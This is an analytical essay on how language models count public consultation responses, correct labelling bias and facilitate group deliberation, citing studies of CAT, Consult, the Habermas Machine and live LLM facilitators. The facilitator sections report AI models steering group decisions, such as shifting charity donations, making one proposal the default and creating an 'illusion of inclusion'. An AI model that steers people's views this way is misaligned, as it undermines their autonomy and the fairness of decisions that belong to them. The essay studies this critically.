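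## Can a model's counts of public opinion be trusted?

A consultation report might state that 13.5% of respondents want an AI assistant to tell a relative when someone stops taking their medication. In a system like Consult, a model draws up a list of themes and marks which ones each written answer mentions, and software adds up the marks to get that percentage. The model's biases can affect every stage except the adding up.

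### The list of themes decides what anyone can count

Suppose one model sorts the ten answers about medication by putting the first three under "leave the decision to the person" and the next five under "keep the person safe". Safety is then the most common view, by five to three. Another model splits the five safety answers into "urge them to see a doctor" (two answers), "warn them of the dangers" (one) and "tell someone else" (two). Leaving the decision to the person is now the most common view, although neither model has misread an answer.

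A view that has no theme of its own isn't counted. If the list has no theme about money, the person who couldn't afford the pills isn't included in any total. Ruth's case is harder to spot. If the list includes "don't nag" but nothing about telling other people, her answer gets a label and looks fully counted, but what she said about telling other people is left out.

The Department for Transport tested this stage of its Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT), which it built and evaluated with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The tool runs Google's Gemini models over the answers several times, in a different random order each time, and another model merges the themes they propose. In a blind test, people and the tool analysed the same answers separately. Across 11 questions, the tool found 124 of the people's 165 themes (75%), with a range of 57%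 to 85% per question. Only half of the tool's themes matched one of the people's. The evaluation doesn't distinguish between unmatched themes that were real but overlooked by people, those people thought too minor to list, and those the tool invented.

Staff therefore review the list before the tool counts anything. They read a random sample of answers and can add, reword, merge or delete themes. In the department's example, with 5,000 answers and 15 themes that each appear in at least 5% of them, staff would start by reading 120 answers. A theme that common would almost certainly appear in the sample, but a view held by 1% of respondents, or 50 people, would have a 30% chance of not appearing. The tool also lists rare themes that it rates as relevant to policy. This helps staff find rare views, but which ones they are shown depends on the model's ratings.

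In live consultations, 90% of the final themes were already on the tool's list. This is a weaker test than the blind one, because the reviewers had seen the list before deciding what was missing. When the Incubator for AI evaluated its own tool, Consult, on the disability benefits consultation, reviewers could mark an answer "None of the above" if it raised a topic the list didn't cover. They marked 4.5% of answers this way. The list probably wasn't missing any common theme, but at that rate, a consultation with 100,000 answers would have 4,500 that raised a topic the list didn't cover.

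### How a rare theme is miscounted

The earlier formula for measured support also works for themes. It is easier to use here with a hit rate, the share of answers mentioning the theme that the model labels correctly, and a false-alarm rate, the share of other answers that it labels anyway:

observed share = true share × hit rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate.

Suppose 10% of people mention telling a relative. A model that labels loosely, with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, will give an estimate of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 13.5%. A stricter model, with rates of 60% and 1%, will give 6.9%.

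| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Overall accuracy | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 90% | 5% | 94.5% | 13.5% |
| Strict | 60% | 1% | 95.1% | 6.9% |
| Never uses the label | 0% | 0% | 90% | 0% |

The generous model overcounts the theme by about a third and the strict one undercounts it by about a third, yet both classify about 95% of answers correctly. A model that never marked the theme as present would still classify about 90% correctly.

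When CAT assigned people's themes to 9,098 answers in the blind test, it performed much like the generous model. CAT found 90% of the labels that people had assigned, and people agreed with 71% of the labels it assigned. For the generous model, these figures would be 90% and 67%. CAT probably assigned about a quarter more labels than people did, but this is a rough estimate because the published figures are averages across answers.

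CAT also agreed with people on 93% of all the yes-or-no decisions about whether an answer mentioned a theme. Most answers mention few themes, so most of those decisions were easy "no"s. On ten questions, the Department for Transport could compare CAT with individual people. CAT agreed with them on 92% of decisions, but only 72% when the department gave "yes" and "no" equal weight. People agreed with one another about as often, at 92% and 70%, so by this measure CAT was about as good as a human coder.

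### Does a vote among models help?

CAT assigns a theme to an answer only if most of several model runs assign it. Suppose three models all had the generous model's error rates but made their mistakes independently. A majority vote would raise the hit rate to 97% and cut the false-alarm rate to 0.7%, so the observed share would be 10.4%. If all three made the same mistakes, the observed share would stay at 13.5%. CAT's models come from one family, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. The department found that voting improved the results, but the tool still assigned themes too often in the blind test.

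*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes correcting several imperfect sets of labels by comparing them with one another, without trusted human labels. The method can allow for shared causes of error that researchers have recorded, such as the length of a text. It fails if the labellers' errors share a cause that nobody recorded. A leaning that several models picked up in training could easily be such a cause.

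CAT's margins of error don't solve the problem either. The software calculates them by resampling the labelled answers, so they cover sampling error but not mislabelling. The department had hoped to use the model's confidence to identify doubtful labels, but the model was almost equally confident about every label, including the wrong ones. In its guidance, the department tells staff to write "a dominant view was" instead of an exact percentage. That's sensible, especially since people choose whether to respond to a consultation, but staff still need to know which view is dominant.

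### What happens when reviewers see the labels first

Evaluators often use an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the hit rate with the share of the model's labels that people accept. CAT scored 0.75 in the blind test and 0.93 in live consultations, where researchers saw its labels and changed the ones they disagreed with. Part of the difference may be because the live consultations asked different questions and some used upgraded models. The department also warns of anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see. The direction of the errors also changed, with CAT missing slightly more labels than it wrongly added in the live consultations.

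The Incubator for AI's test of its tool, Consult, can't show how people would have labelled answers from scratch, because every reviewer saw Consult's labels first. In the test, 125 people checked 87,738 answers. Consult scored 0.816 against a single reviewer, while two reviewers scored 0.710 against each other, and the team concluded that Consult was closer to people than people were to one another. The design of this comparison favours Consult, since two editors who separately correct the same draft will usually each end up closer to the draft than to each other. Reviewers left Consult's labels unchanged on 73% of answers. Two reviewers who did this independently would both leave the labels unchanged on only 53%, and would match on the rest only if they made the same corrections. They matched on 65% overall.

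Consult's results on a campaign's responses are another reason for caution. It scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against two sets of reviewers in the first round of checks, then about 0.86 against a single reviewer in the second. The jump, which the evaluation doesn't explain, suggests that such a score can depend heavily on who does the checking and how.

The evidence on rankings is more encouraging, because only 4 of Consult's 140 common themes moved more than two places after reviewers corrected the labels. But the analysis left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers, where a small false-alarm rate distorts the results most. DSIT describes the tool's output as only a guide, which civil servants must check before using it in a report.

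Neither team found its tool less accurate for the groups it tested. Consult's scores were almost identical for people with and without a disability (0.819 and 0.815). In the Department for Transport's analysis of 3,612 answers to three questions, demographic characteristics explained about 0.1% of the variation in CAT's accuracy. Scores were less than 3 points higher for Asian and mixed-ethnicity respondents than for white respondents. The difference for people whose main language wasn't English was about 1 point and not statistically significant.

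Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* reported the opposite, that CAT was systematically less accurate for some groups. The evaluation says the team assessed *whether* this was so, and the article seems to have left out that word. The evaluation's finding is limited, though, because its respondents all came from an online recruitment service and only 11 were aged 70 or over. The team also didn't test whether the tool was more likely to leave some groups' concerns off the list of themes.

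### Could another reasonable model reverse the finding?

Organisers often also want to compare groups. Suppose 10% of people in each of two groups of 5,000 mention a theme. The model has a 90% hit rate for both groups, but its false-alarm rate is 5% for one and 2% for the other, perhaps because the first group wrote longer answers. The model's estimates will then be 13.5% and 10.8%, a highly significant difference on a standard test, though another model might show no difference.

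Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often a model's labels lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. They collected 37 classification tasks from published social science, such as labelling sentences from British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models labelled the texts, with at least five differently worded prompts for each task. The researchers tested 2,361 comparisons between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They ran each test once with human labels and again with the labels from each model and prompt.

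The term "LLM hacking" describes cases where a model's labels lead to a different conclusion than human labels do. It is named after p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result, but it can happen without any intention to mislead. When the human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one 26% of the time. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. With the two situations weighted equally, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was 31%. For the smallest models it was 50%, close to the 53% for random labels.

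Someone who wanted a particular answer could get much less accurate results by choosing the model and prompt to suit it. For 94% of the comparisons with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 68% of the comparisons with a real difference, at least one combination reversed it. Limiting the choice to the seven best models lowered the first figure to 70%. An organiser could defend any of these choices on its own, and a reader who saw only the final result could not know about the others.

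High accuracy did little to prevent wrong conclusions. On one task, a model with an F1 score of 0.93 still had a 50% risk of reaching the wrong conclusion. These errors were most common when a result was close to the threshold for statistical significance, where changing a few labels can change the conclusion.

That last point is also a reason not to read the 31% as the chance that a consultation's main finding is wrong. Some human results near the threshold could be due to chance. About half of the comparisons split the texts by keyword, which isn't how most officials would define a group. The researchers also removed texts that human labellers disagreed on and treated the remaining labels as correct. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, although the gains from larger models were already getting smaller.

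The researchers cut the risk of error to about 20% by using only 1,000 human labels and no model labels. Most of the remaining errors were probably failures to detect real differences because the sample was smaller. Even with 100 human labels, they found false differences only about 10% of the time, compared with 30–40% when they mixed human and model labels without correcting for the model's mistakes.

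### Correcting the count with 400 answers read by people

People can also use their labels to correct the model's. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out the method. The model labels every answer, and people label a random sample of them. The average difference between the two sets of labels in the sample is an estimate of the model's bias, so

corrected share = model's share over all answers + average of (human label − model label) in the sample.

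A label is 1 if the answer mentions the theme and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose there are 10,000 answers, the generous model reports 13.5%, and staff read 400 answers chosen at random. On average, 40 of the 400 will mention the theme. The model will find 36 of them and miss 4, and it will wrongly label 18 of the other 360. The average difference between the staff's labels and the model's is (4 − 18)/400, or −3.5 percentage points. Adding this to 13.5% gives the true 10%.

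A real sample won't match these averages exactly, so the estimate needs an interval. Its standard error is the square root of two terms added together. The first is the variance of the human-minus-model differences divided by 400, and the second is the variance of the model's labels divided by 10,000:

√(0.0538/400 + 0.1168/10,000) = 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points.

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of 2.4 points either side.

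| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels for all 10,000 answers | 13.5% | 12.8% to 14.2% |
| Human labels for 400 answers | 10.0% | 7.1% to 12.9% |
| Both, with the correction | 10.0% | 7.6% to 12.4% |

The corrected interval is much wider than the model's, but it is in the right place. The model's contribution is modest, since staff could get an equally narrow interval without it by reading about 620 answers instead of 400.

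A poor model can make the estimate less precise. With an 80% hit rate and a 20% false-alarm rate, the corrected interval would extend 4.2 points on either side, compared with 2.9 points for the 400 human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by relying less on the model when its labels are worse.

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to comparisons between groups, using a method called design-based supervised learning. In one of its simulations, labels were 90% accurate, but the uncorrected 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. The correction raised this to the intended 95%.

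The method also lets staff read some kinds of answer more often than others. Staff divide each human-minus-model difference by that answer's chance of selection, so an answer with a 4% chance stands for 25 answers. In the example, staff could draw 200 answers from the 1,350 that the model labelled and 200 from the 8,650 that it didn't. This would narrow the interval to about 1.6 points either side with no extra reading. Staff must know each answer's chance of selection, and every answer must have some chance, so they can't just pick the ones that look interesting.

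Baumann and colleagues tested this method and a related one. Both greatly reduced the number of false differences, but they missed real differences more often, at a rate up to 60 percentage points higher than when human and model labels were mixed without correction. The researchers consider this trade-off unavoidable. An organiser who has corrected the labels should therefore hesitate to announce that two groups hold the same view, because the sample may have been too small to show a difference.

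The work required is unlikely to be the main obstacle to correcting the counts. CAT's users took between one and five hours to review themes against 100 answers, so reading 400 at that pace would take 4 to 20 hours per question. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists software that does the calculations. Both government teams had people check the tools' labels, but neither evaluation describes using those checks to correct the counts.

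### What the correction can't repair

The correction adjusts the share for each theme on the list, so it can't account for a theme the list lacks. Staff could still find missing themes by writing down any point in the 400 answers that the list doesn't cover. A view held by 1% of people has a 98% chance of appearing at least once in a random sample of that size. Staff would then have to add the theme to the list and run the model over every answer again.

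Rare views remain hard to count even when they are on the list. If 1% of people hold a view, and the model detects it in 90% of them but also wrongly attributes it to 1% of everyone else, the model's count will be about 1.9%. Correcting this with 400 human labels gives an interval from zero to about 2.1%, so the organisers of a consultation of 10,000 people couldn't tell whether the view had 200 supporters or hardly any.

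The method also treats the human labels as correct. If staff overlook the theme in one in five of the answers that mention it, the corrected share will tend towards 8% instead of 10%. The error could be larger if staff see the model's labels first. Suppose they spot all 4 of the generous model's misses but remove only 9 of its 18 false alarms. The correction shrinks to 1.25 points, which gives a share of 12.25%. Staff should therefore label the sample before they see the model's labels, which neither Consult's reviewers nor CAT's live reviewers could do.

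Having two people label each answer independently would expose some of the mistakes, and *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses the statistical side of the problem. But careful readers can disagree without either being mistaken. One might count Ruth's "somebody ought to know" as support for telling a relative, and another might think she meant her brother's doctor. Reading more answers won't settle that, so the organisers have to either ask Ruth or decide what the theme covers and publish the definition with the count.

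## Can a model that guides a discussion steer the group?

When people discuss a question before answering it, a model that guides the discussion can change their opinions as well as how those opinions are recorded. Researchers call such a model a facilitator. Some facilitators collect each person's opinion in private and draft a statement for the group, while others join a live chat, where they summarize what people have said and ask questions.

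The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system, drafts statements to help people find common ground. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

### From five opinions to one statement

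Suppose Ruth joins four other people to discuss whether an AI assistant should ever tell a relative that someone has stopped taking their medication. Each person privately writes a short opinion. A language model reads all five opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements for the group. A smaller model then uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the statements.

The system combines the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the drafts two at a time. A draft that beats every other draft by a majority wins overall. If the majorities form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the rule in effect sets aside the weakest of them. The system can repeat this simulated election to produce several winning drafts.

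The five people rank the drafts they receive, and the same rule picks a winner from their real votes. Each person then writes a private critique of the winning draft. The system uses the critiques, the original opinions and the winning draft to produce revised drafts, which the group also ranks. Finally, everyone chooses between the first winner and the winning revised draft. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

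| Stage | How a model could bias the result | What participants can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the question | A model wrote the list of possible questions, which researchers then checked | Answer in their own words |
| Drafting statements | It could leave out a view or word it weakly | Object in their critiques |
| Predicting rankings | It could misjudge some people more often than others | Very little, because they never see the losing drafts |
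| Voting | It has already narrowed the choice | Rank the remaining drafts with real votes |
| Revising | It could respond to some critiques and ignore others | Rank the new drafts or keep the old statement |

A mistake in the predicted rankings is the hardest to notice. Suppose Ruth and two others would prefer a draft that says somebody should know, while the other two would prefer one that says the assistant should tell nobody. If the model wrongly predicts from Ruth's comment "It shouldn't nag" that she would prefer the second draft, that draft wins the simulated vote 3–2, and the group may never see the one most of them wanted. Repeating the election would help if the mistake was random, but not if the model always misread opinions like Ruth's.

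The Schulze voting method does prevent one kind of distortion. Similar drafts can't split the vote, so a view doesn't lose support just because the model wrote several versions of it.

Choosing the rule is also a choice about fairness. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out that organisers could change the rule to give minorities more influence. An earlier version of the system tried several rules, from one that counted everyone equally to one that considered only the most dissatisfied person.

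*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises broader objections to the design. Palomo Hernández argues that the system's goal, training data and voting rule all reflect particular ideas of what deliberation should achieve. Volpe objects that Habermas never argued for organising deliberation around reaching consensus. Designing a system to win the widest endorsement can favour wording that everyone can accept over wording that makes a disagreement clear. Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly, without sharing every view in it.

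### What happened in the groups

The experiments involved 5,734 UK adults, usually in groups of five. Most came from an online recruitment platform, but 200 joined a virtual citizens' assembly whose members matched the population by age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region.

Tessler and colleagues also compared the machine with human mediators. They randomly chose one member of each of 75 groups to mediate, trained them to write group statements, and offered them a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. Independent raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority view. The mediators were amateurs, and the groups didn't critique or revise the statements, so we can't tell how the full procedure would compare with a professional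 mediator.

People's opinions also moved closer together. Agreement, measured as the difference between the shares of a group on each side, rose by about 8 points on average. On this measure, a group split four to one scores 60 points. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

They then examined whether the statements favoured the majority. They defined the minority as the people whose initial rating was on the less popular side of the question, on average 29% of a divided group. Using embeddings, they placed every opinion and statement on a line from disagreement to agreement and estimated how strongly each side had influenced the statement. In simplified form,

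statement's position = (1 − *w*) × majority's average position + *w* × minority's average position,

where *w* is the weight of the minority view. In the first statements, *w* was 0.29, exactly the minority's share. After the critiques it was 0.36. If the majority's average was 80 on a scale of 100 and the minority's was 20, the statement would move from about 63 to 58. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals more to the majority, which leaves the minority with more to criticise.

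Yet opinions moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29–32% of discussions that began with a disagreement, and the minority grew in 20–26%. A statement can therefore give a minority extra space while some of its members change their minds. The measure is also rough, since an opinion's position on the line explained only 41% of the variation in how strongly people said they agreed or disagreed.

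### Did people learn from one another or from the model?

The group statement contains other people's arguments, so participants might have changed their minds just from reading them. To test this, Tessler and colleagues had another 372 people read and rate one another's opinions without any group statement. Agreement in these groups didn't change.

The researchers conclude that mediation does more than expose people to other views. That seems right, but the model could still be influencing them. If people change their views after reading the model's statement but not after reading the opinions it came from, something about the statement must matter. It might help people notice what they have in common, or it might persuade them through its emphasis and polished prose. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, which suggests that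 a good summary can bring people together whoever writes it. The analysis doesn't show whether the machine's summaries tend to move people toward particular positions.

All the groups in the citizens' assembly discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them, opinions shifted in a consistent direction across groups. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country from 39% to 51%, and support for encouraging national pride from 42% to 57%. The groups may have found the same arguments convincing, but they also all used the same model, which may have steered them.

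To check for model bias, the researchers counted how many of each group's statements were more favourable to a proposal than the group's median opinion. They then tested whether groups with more such statements moved further in favour. The estimated effect was 0.11 (standard error 0.07), which isn't statistically significant. They take this as evidence that bias in the model didn't cause the shifts.

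The result is too uncertain to rule out steering. The 95% range runs from about −0.03 to 0.25. Taken literally, replacing a set of statements that were all less favourable than the median with a set that were all more favourable could do anything from reducing the share of people who moved in favour by 3 points to increasing it by 25. The test would also miss a model that leaned equally in every group, because it compares groups whose statements leaned by different amounts.

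Gains for both asylum and national pride make a simple left-wing or right-wing bias less likely. But when Tsirtsis and colleagues had models rewrite posts, the shifts also didn't follow party lines, so a mixed pattern doesn't rule out model influence. As with interviewers, a clearer test would compare groups randomly assigned to models with different leanings.

A model can also improve a conversation without pushing people toward agreement. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in each divisive political conversation an assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation as better, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but neither person's policy positions changed.

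### A live facilitator and real donations

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), also at Google DeepMind, studied live discussion in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*. Their two experiments had 879 participants, counting a few people who took part twice. Participants in groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide a donation among three charities, then each submitted their own division. Every group did this three times, with different charities each time. The researchers donated $7,200 and gave more weight to the groups that agreed most.

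The first experiment, with 204 participants, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators, all with the same short prompt. The second, with 675 participants, used only Gemini and compared two facilitation strategies against having no facilitator. In one strategy, the facilitator mostly summarised the discussion, and in the other it followed a list of principles for dealing with problems such as a quiet member or people agreeing without giving reasons.

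| Second experiment | No facilitator | Summarising | Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in agreement (points out of 100) | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Share for the Global Fund for Women, compared with no facilitator | n/a | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |
| Participants' messages per discussion | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality (variance in messages per person) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard" (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
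| Satisfaction with the outcome (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Neither strategy significantly increased agreement, though there was little room for improvement because at least half of the unfacilitated discussions already ended in complete agreement. But the division of money among the charities changed, and the Global Fund for Women's share fell by 5.5 percentage points. The average charity received a third of each donation, so this drop was about a sixth of a typical share.

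Parisi and colleagues call their analysis of this steering exploratory, and they hadn't chosen the sample size to detect it. They compared nine charities under two strategies, making 18 comparisons, and report no correction for multiple testing. About one of the 18 would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance alone. The two results for the Global Fund for Women are much stronger, with p-values below 0.001, and would pass even a strict corrected threshold of 0.05/18, or about 0.003. But they aren't independent, because both use the same unfacilitated discussions for comparison. If those groups happened to be unusually generous to the charity, both facilitators would seem to have reduced its share.

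It is also unclear whether the tests counted people or groups. Each group discussed every charity once, so about 75 groups, or 225 people, contributed to each average. People who have just agreed on a division give similar answers, so three answers from one group provide less evidence than three independent ones. If the tests counted every person separately and group members always agreed completely, a p-value of 0.001 should be about 0.06. The shift may well be real, but another experiment needs to confirm it.

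### How could a neutral facilitator move the money?

Parisi and colleagues think that facilitators gave unusual proposals more influence by repeating them. In one discussion from the first experiment, a participant called Bear wanted to give 20% to a charity for orphans and the rest to two animal charities. Alligator wanted to give the orphans nothing, but was willing to change. Gemini restated both proposals, and Bear offered to go along with Alligator's. Gemini's next message gave the group a choice between approving Alligator's proposal and making a case for giving the orphans "a smaller symbolic percentage". All three participants approved the proposal. They might have done so anyway, but Gemini had made one person's tentative suggestion the default and described the alternative as a token gesture.

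GPT-5 mini went further in another discussion by proposing three divisions before any participant had proposed one. It labelled one of them "urgent need". Two of the three participants later picked options from its list.

In the second experiment, both facilitators were instructed not to introduce their own ideas, yet the Global Fund for Women still received less. Repetition could explain this, because if the most unusual proposals for a charity tend to be low, repeating them will tend to reduce its share. That would count as model bias even if the model had no view about women's charities.

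A human facilitator might do the same thing. Parisi and colleagues had no human facilitator for comparison, because groups rarely hire one for a five-minute meeting. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) did include one, in an experiment with 281 groups of five. Each member had different information about three fictional cities, and the group had to choose the best host for a sporting event. GPT-4o got groups to share more facts than an untrained human facilitator did, partly because it addressed people by name much more often. But groups with GPT-4o chose the best city 23% of the time, and groups with no facilitator 31%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

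Results were better in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, where Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a similar hiring task. A model that summarised, encouraged quiet members and argued against hasty agreement increased the share of groups that unanimously chose the best candidate from 32.6% to 56.5%. The model wasn't told which candidate was best.

Researchers can tell whether a facilitator's influence helped in these tasks because they have a correct answer, but there is no correct way to divide money among charities. A facilitator that asked for reasons might have led people to reconsider a hasty preference, and some of them might be glad they did. The experiment can show that the facilitator influenced the donations, but not that groups without a facilitator made better ones.

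### Why approval can't rule out bias

Participants in the second charity experiment significantly preferred having a facilitator. Almost 200 of their comments explaining why were about inclusion, such as "made sure everyone was heard". But participation was no more equal with a facilitator than without one, and people sent slightly fewer messages. The summarising facilitator wrote more words than all three participants combined.

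Parisi and colleagues call this an illusion of inclusion, and report that participants trusted the process more when facilitators influenced the outcome. The evidence for trust is weaker than the evidence for preference, because their published questionnaire has no question about trust, and people felt no more satisfied or heard with a facilitator in ratings taken right after each discussion. Message counts are also a limited measure of inclusion, since someone who sends the same number of messages might reasonably feel more included if the facilitator acknowledges them.

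In Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, the mismatch was reversed. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the groups facilitated by GPT-4o, 47% of those with a human facilitator and 39% of those with none. Yet people in all these groups gave similar ratings for how much they had contributed and influenced the decision, so their ratings were an unreliable guide to how much participation had changed.

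High approval can't show that a process was unbiased, but approval still matters for legitimacy. People who feel that a process ignored them have a reason to reject its result, and their complaints can alert organisers to a real problem. If most participants disliked a group statement, it would be hard to claim that it represented them, so low approval can count heavily against a process.

A survey can't detect steering that leaves people's answers unchanged. In the charity experiment, satisfaction averaged 4.5 out of 5 both with and without a facilitator, even though the donations shifted. Participants could not have noticed the shift, because it showed up only in averages over many groups. For the same reason, the high approval ratings for Moral Graph Elicitation don't rule out steering.

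Approval is even weaker evidence when developers have trained a system to win it. Tessler and colleagues trained the Habermas Machine on statements that earlier participants had rated highly and on how people ranked them. Its high ratings show that the training worked. But if people liked two statements that leaned in different directions, this training would do nothing to discourage the lean. After two-thirds of discussions, participants said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. They may have learned something, preferred the writing or been persuaded by it, and we can't tell which from their answer.

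### Why minorities can gain in one design and lose in another

The two systems give people who disagree with the rest of their group very different chances to influence the result.

| | Habermas Machine | Charity discussions |
|---|---|---|
| How people contribute | Privately, in writing | In a five-minute live chat |
| What the model produces | Statements for the group to rank | Summaries, questions and prompts |
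| What a dissenter can do | Write an opinion, vote and submit a critique | Speak up during the chat and keep their own final division |
| Pressure to agree | The system looks for the statement with the most support | Groups that agree more have more say over the donations |
| Influence of minority views | In proportion at first, then greater | Not measured |

The Habermas Machine asks everyone for a critique, even if the rest of the group is already happy. Those whose views the first statement neglected are likely to have the most to criticise, so the revision moves towards them. In a live chat, someone whose view is neglected has to interrupt an emerging agreement to get the same attention, and may decide it isn't worth it.

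A live facilitator that keeps repeating one proposal can exaggerate a minority view in one group and erase it in another. In an invented example, two people want to give a charity 40% of the money and a third wants to give it 10%. If nobody changes their mind, the average is 30%, and the dissenter has a third of the influence. If the facilitator keeps returning to the 10% proposal and the other two come down to 25%, the average falls to 20%, and the dissenter has two-thirds of the influence. If it keeps returning to the 40% proposal and the dissenter gives in, the average is 40%, and the dissenter has no influence.

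Group size matters too. In a group of five, a single dissenter writes a fifth of the critiques, and the machine's statements, which averaged 126 words in the comparison with human mediators, have about 25 words per person. Tessler and colleagues tested groups of no more than five, though they expect the method to work in principle for hundreds. Statements for groups that large might represent unusual opinions less well, as the DeliberationBank summaries did.

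The Habermas Machine's figures also cover only people on the less popular side of a yes-or-no question, not those whose opinions are unusual in other ways. Ruth might be one of four people who say an assistant should sometimes tell a relative, while a fifth says it never should. The minority's weight would then describe how well the statement reflected the fifth person's view. It could be proportionate even if the statement left out Ruth's warning that nagging had taught her brother to lie.

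## Can fair representation be guaranteed when the model makes mistakes?

The Habermas Machine looks for one statement that a small group can endorse. With 100 people, a single statement is unlikely to represent both Ruth's view and everyone else's, so organisers might prefer a short list in which each statement represents a different part of the group. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) introduces a way for a model to write such a list, and proves that the list would be fair, in a precise sense, if the model made no mistakes.

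An ordinary election has a fixed set of candidates. In generative social choice, every possible statement on the topic is a candidate, so nobody could vote on them all. A model fills the gap by answering two kinds of query:

- **Prediction:** how much would this person approve this statement?
- **Generation:** which new statement would this group most approve?

"Most approve" needs a definition, because people in the group will disagree. The procedure sets a number *r*, and the model has to find the statement whose *r*-th highest rating is as high as possible. If *r* is the size of the whole group, the model has to maximise the least satisfied person's rating, which favours common ground, whereas if *r* is 1 it only has to please one person. For five statements and 100 people, *r* is 20.

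### What would count as fair?

Fish and colleagues' standard is balanced justified representation. A list of *k* statements for *n* people meets it if there is some way to match every person to one statement on the list so that:

1. each statement has *n*/*k* people, rounded up or down; and
2. no group of at least *n*/*k* people could point to a possible statement and an approval level such that all of them would rate that statement at or above the level, while all of them rate their own matched statement below it.

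With 100 people and a list of five statements, each statement represents 20 people. Suppose 20 people would all rate some unlisted statement at least 5 out of 6. The list is fair only if at least one of them also rates the statement they are matched to 5 or higher.

That protects a group from being ignored completely, but the other 19 could still be unhappy. Fish and colleagues considered a stronger rule, under which no 20 people could all prefer the same unlisted statement to their own, but sometimes no list can satisfy it. Neither rule protects a group of 19, however strongly its members agree.

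The equal numbers matter because ordinary justified representation can leave most of the list unconstrained. In an example from Hafid and colleagues, two very popular opinions on a list of seven might be enough to satisfy it, so the other five could be anything. The balanced version requires each of the seven opinions to represent about a seventh of the participants.

### Five statements for 100 people

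The procedure builds the list one statement at a time. On the medication question, it first asks the model for the statement with the best 20th-highest rating among all 100 people. It matches the 20 people who would rate that statement highest to it and sets them aside. It then repeats the process with the remaining 80, and so on. The results might look like this:

| Round | People left | Statement | Lowest rating among the 20 people matched |
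|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Respect the decision and don't lecture | 6 |
| 2 | 80 | Urge them to see a doctor | 6 |
| 3 | 60 | Explain the dangers, then let them decide | 5 |
| 4 | 40 | Don't nag, but make sure somebody knows | 5 |
| 5 | 20 | Be kind and honest | 2 |

The last statement has to cover everyone who is left, perhaps including both the person who couldn't afford the pills and the person who thinks that telling anyone is a betrayal, so it ends up vague. The list is still fair by the definition, because an exact model would have found any statement that those 20 people all liked better.

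The proof for the whole list uses the same idea. Suppose 20 people would all rate some other statement 5 or more, but all rate their own statement below 5. All 20 were still in the pool at the start of the round in which the procedure set aside the first of them, so the model could have returned the other statement, whose 20th-highest rating was at least 5. An exact model returns a statement whose 20th-highest rating is at least as high, so everyone set aside in that round rates their statement 5 or more. That includes the first of the 20, which contradicts the assumption.

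The guarantee covers every statement anyone could have written, including those no participant proposed. The procedure also needs few queries. In the example, it requires five statements and at most 300 predictions.

### When the model can read only some of the people

The proof assumes that the model can consider everyone left in the pool. This is hard in a large consultation because models can read only so much text at once and may use long texts poorly. If the model can read text from only 16 of the 100 people at a time, no procedure can guarantee a fair list, however many queries it makes.

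Suppose each of 100 people either likes or dislikes each statement. For every set of 16 people there is a niche statement that only those 16 like, and for every set of 20 there is a broader one that only those 20 like. Whichever 16 people the model reads about, their niche statement pleases all of them, so it is a correct answer to the query. Five niche statements please at most 80 people. At least 20 people get nothing they like, even though one broader statement would have pleased 20 of them. Accurate predictions can't help, because the procedure only uses predictions about statements the model has written, and the model never wrote the broader one.

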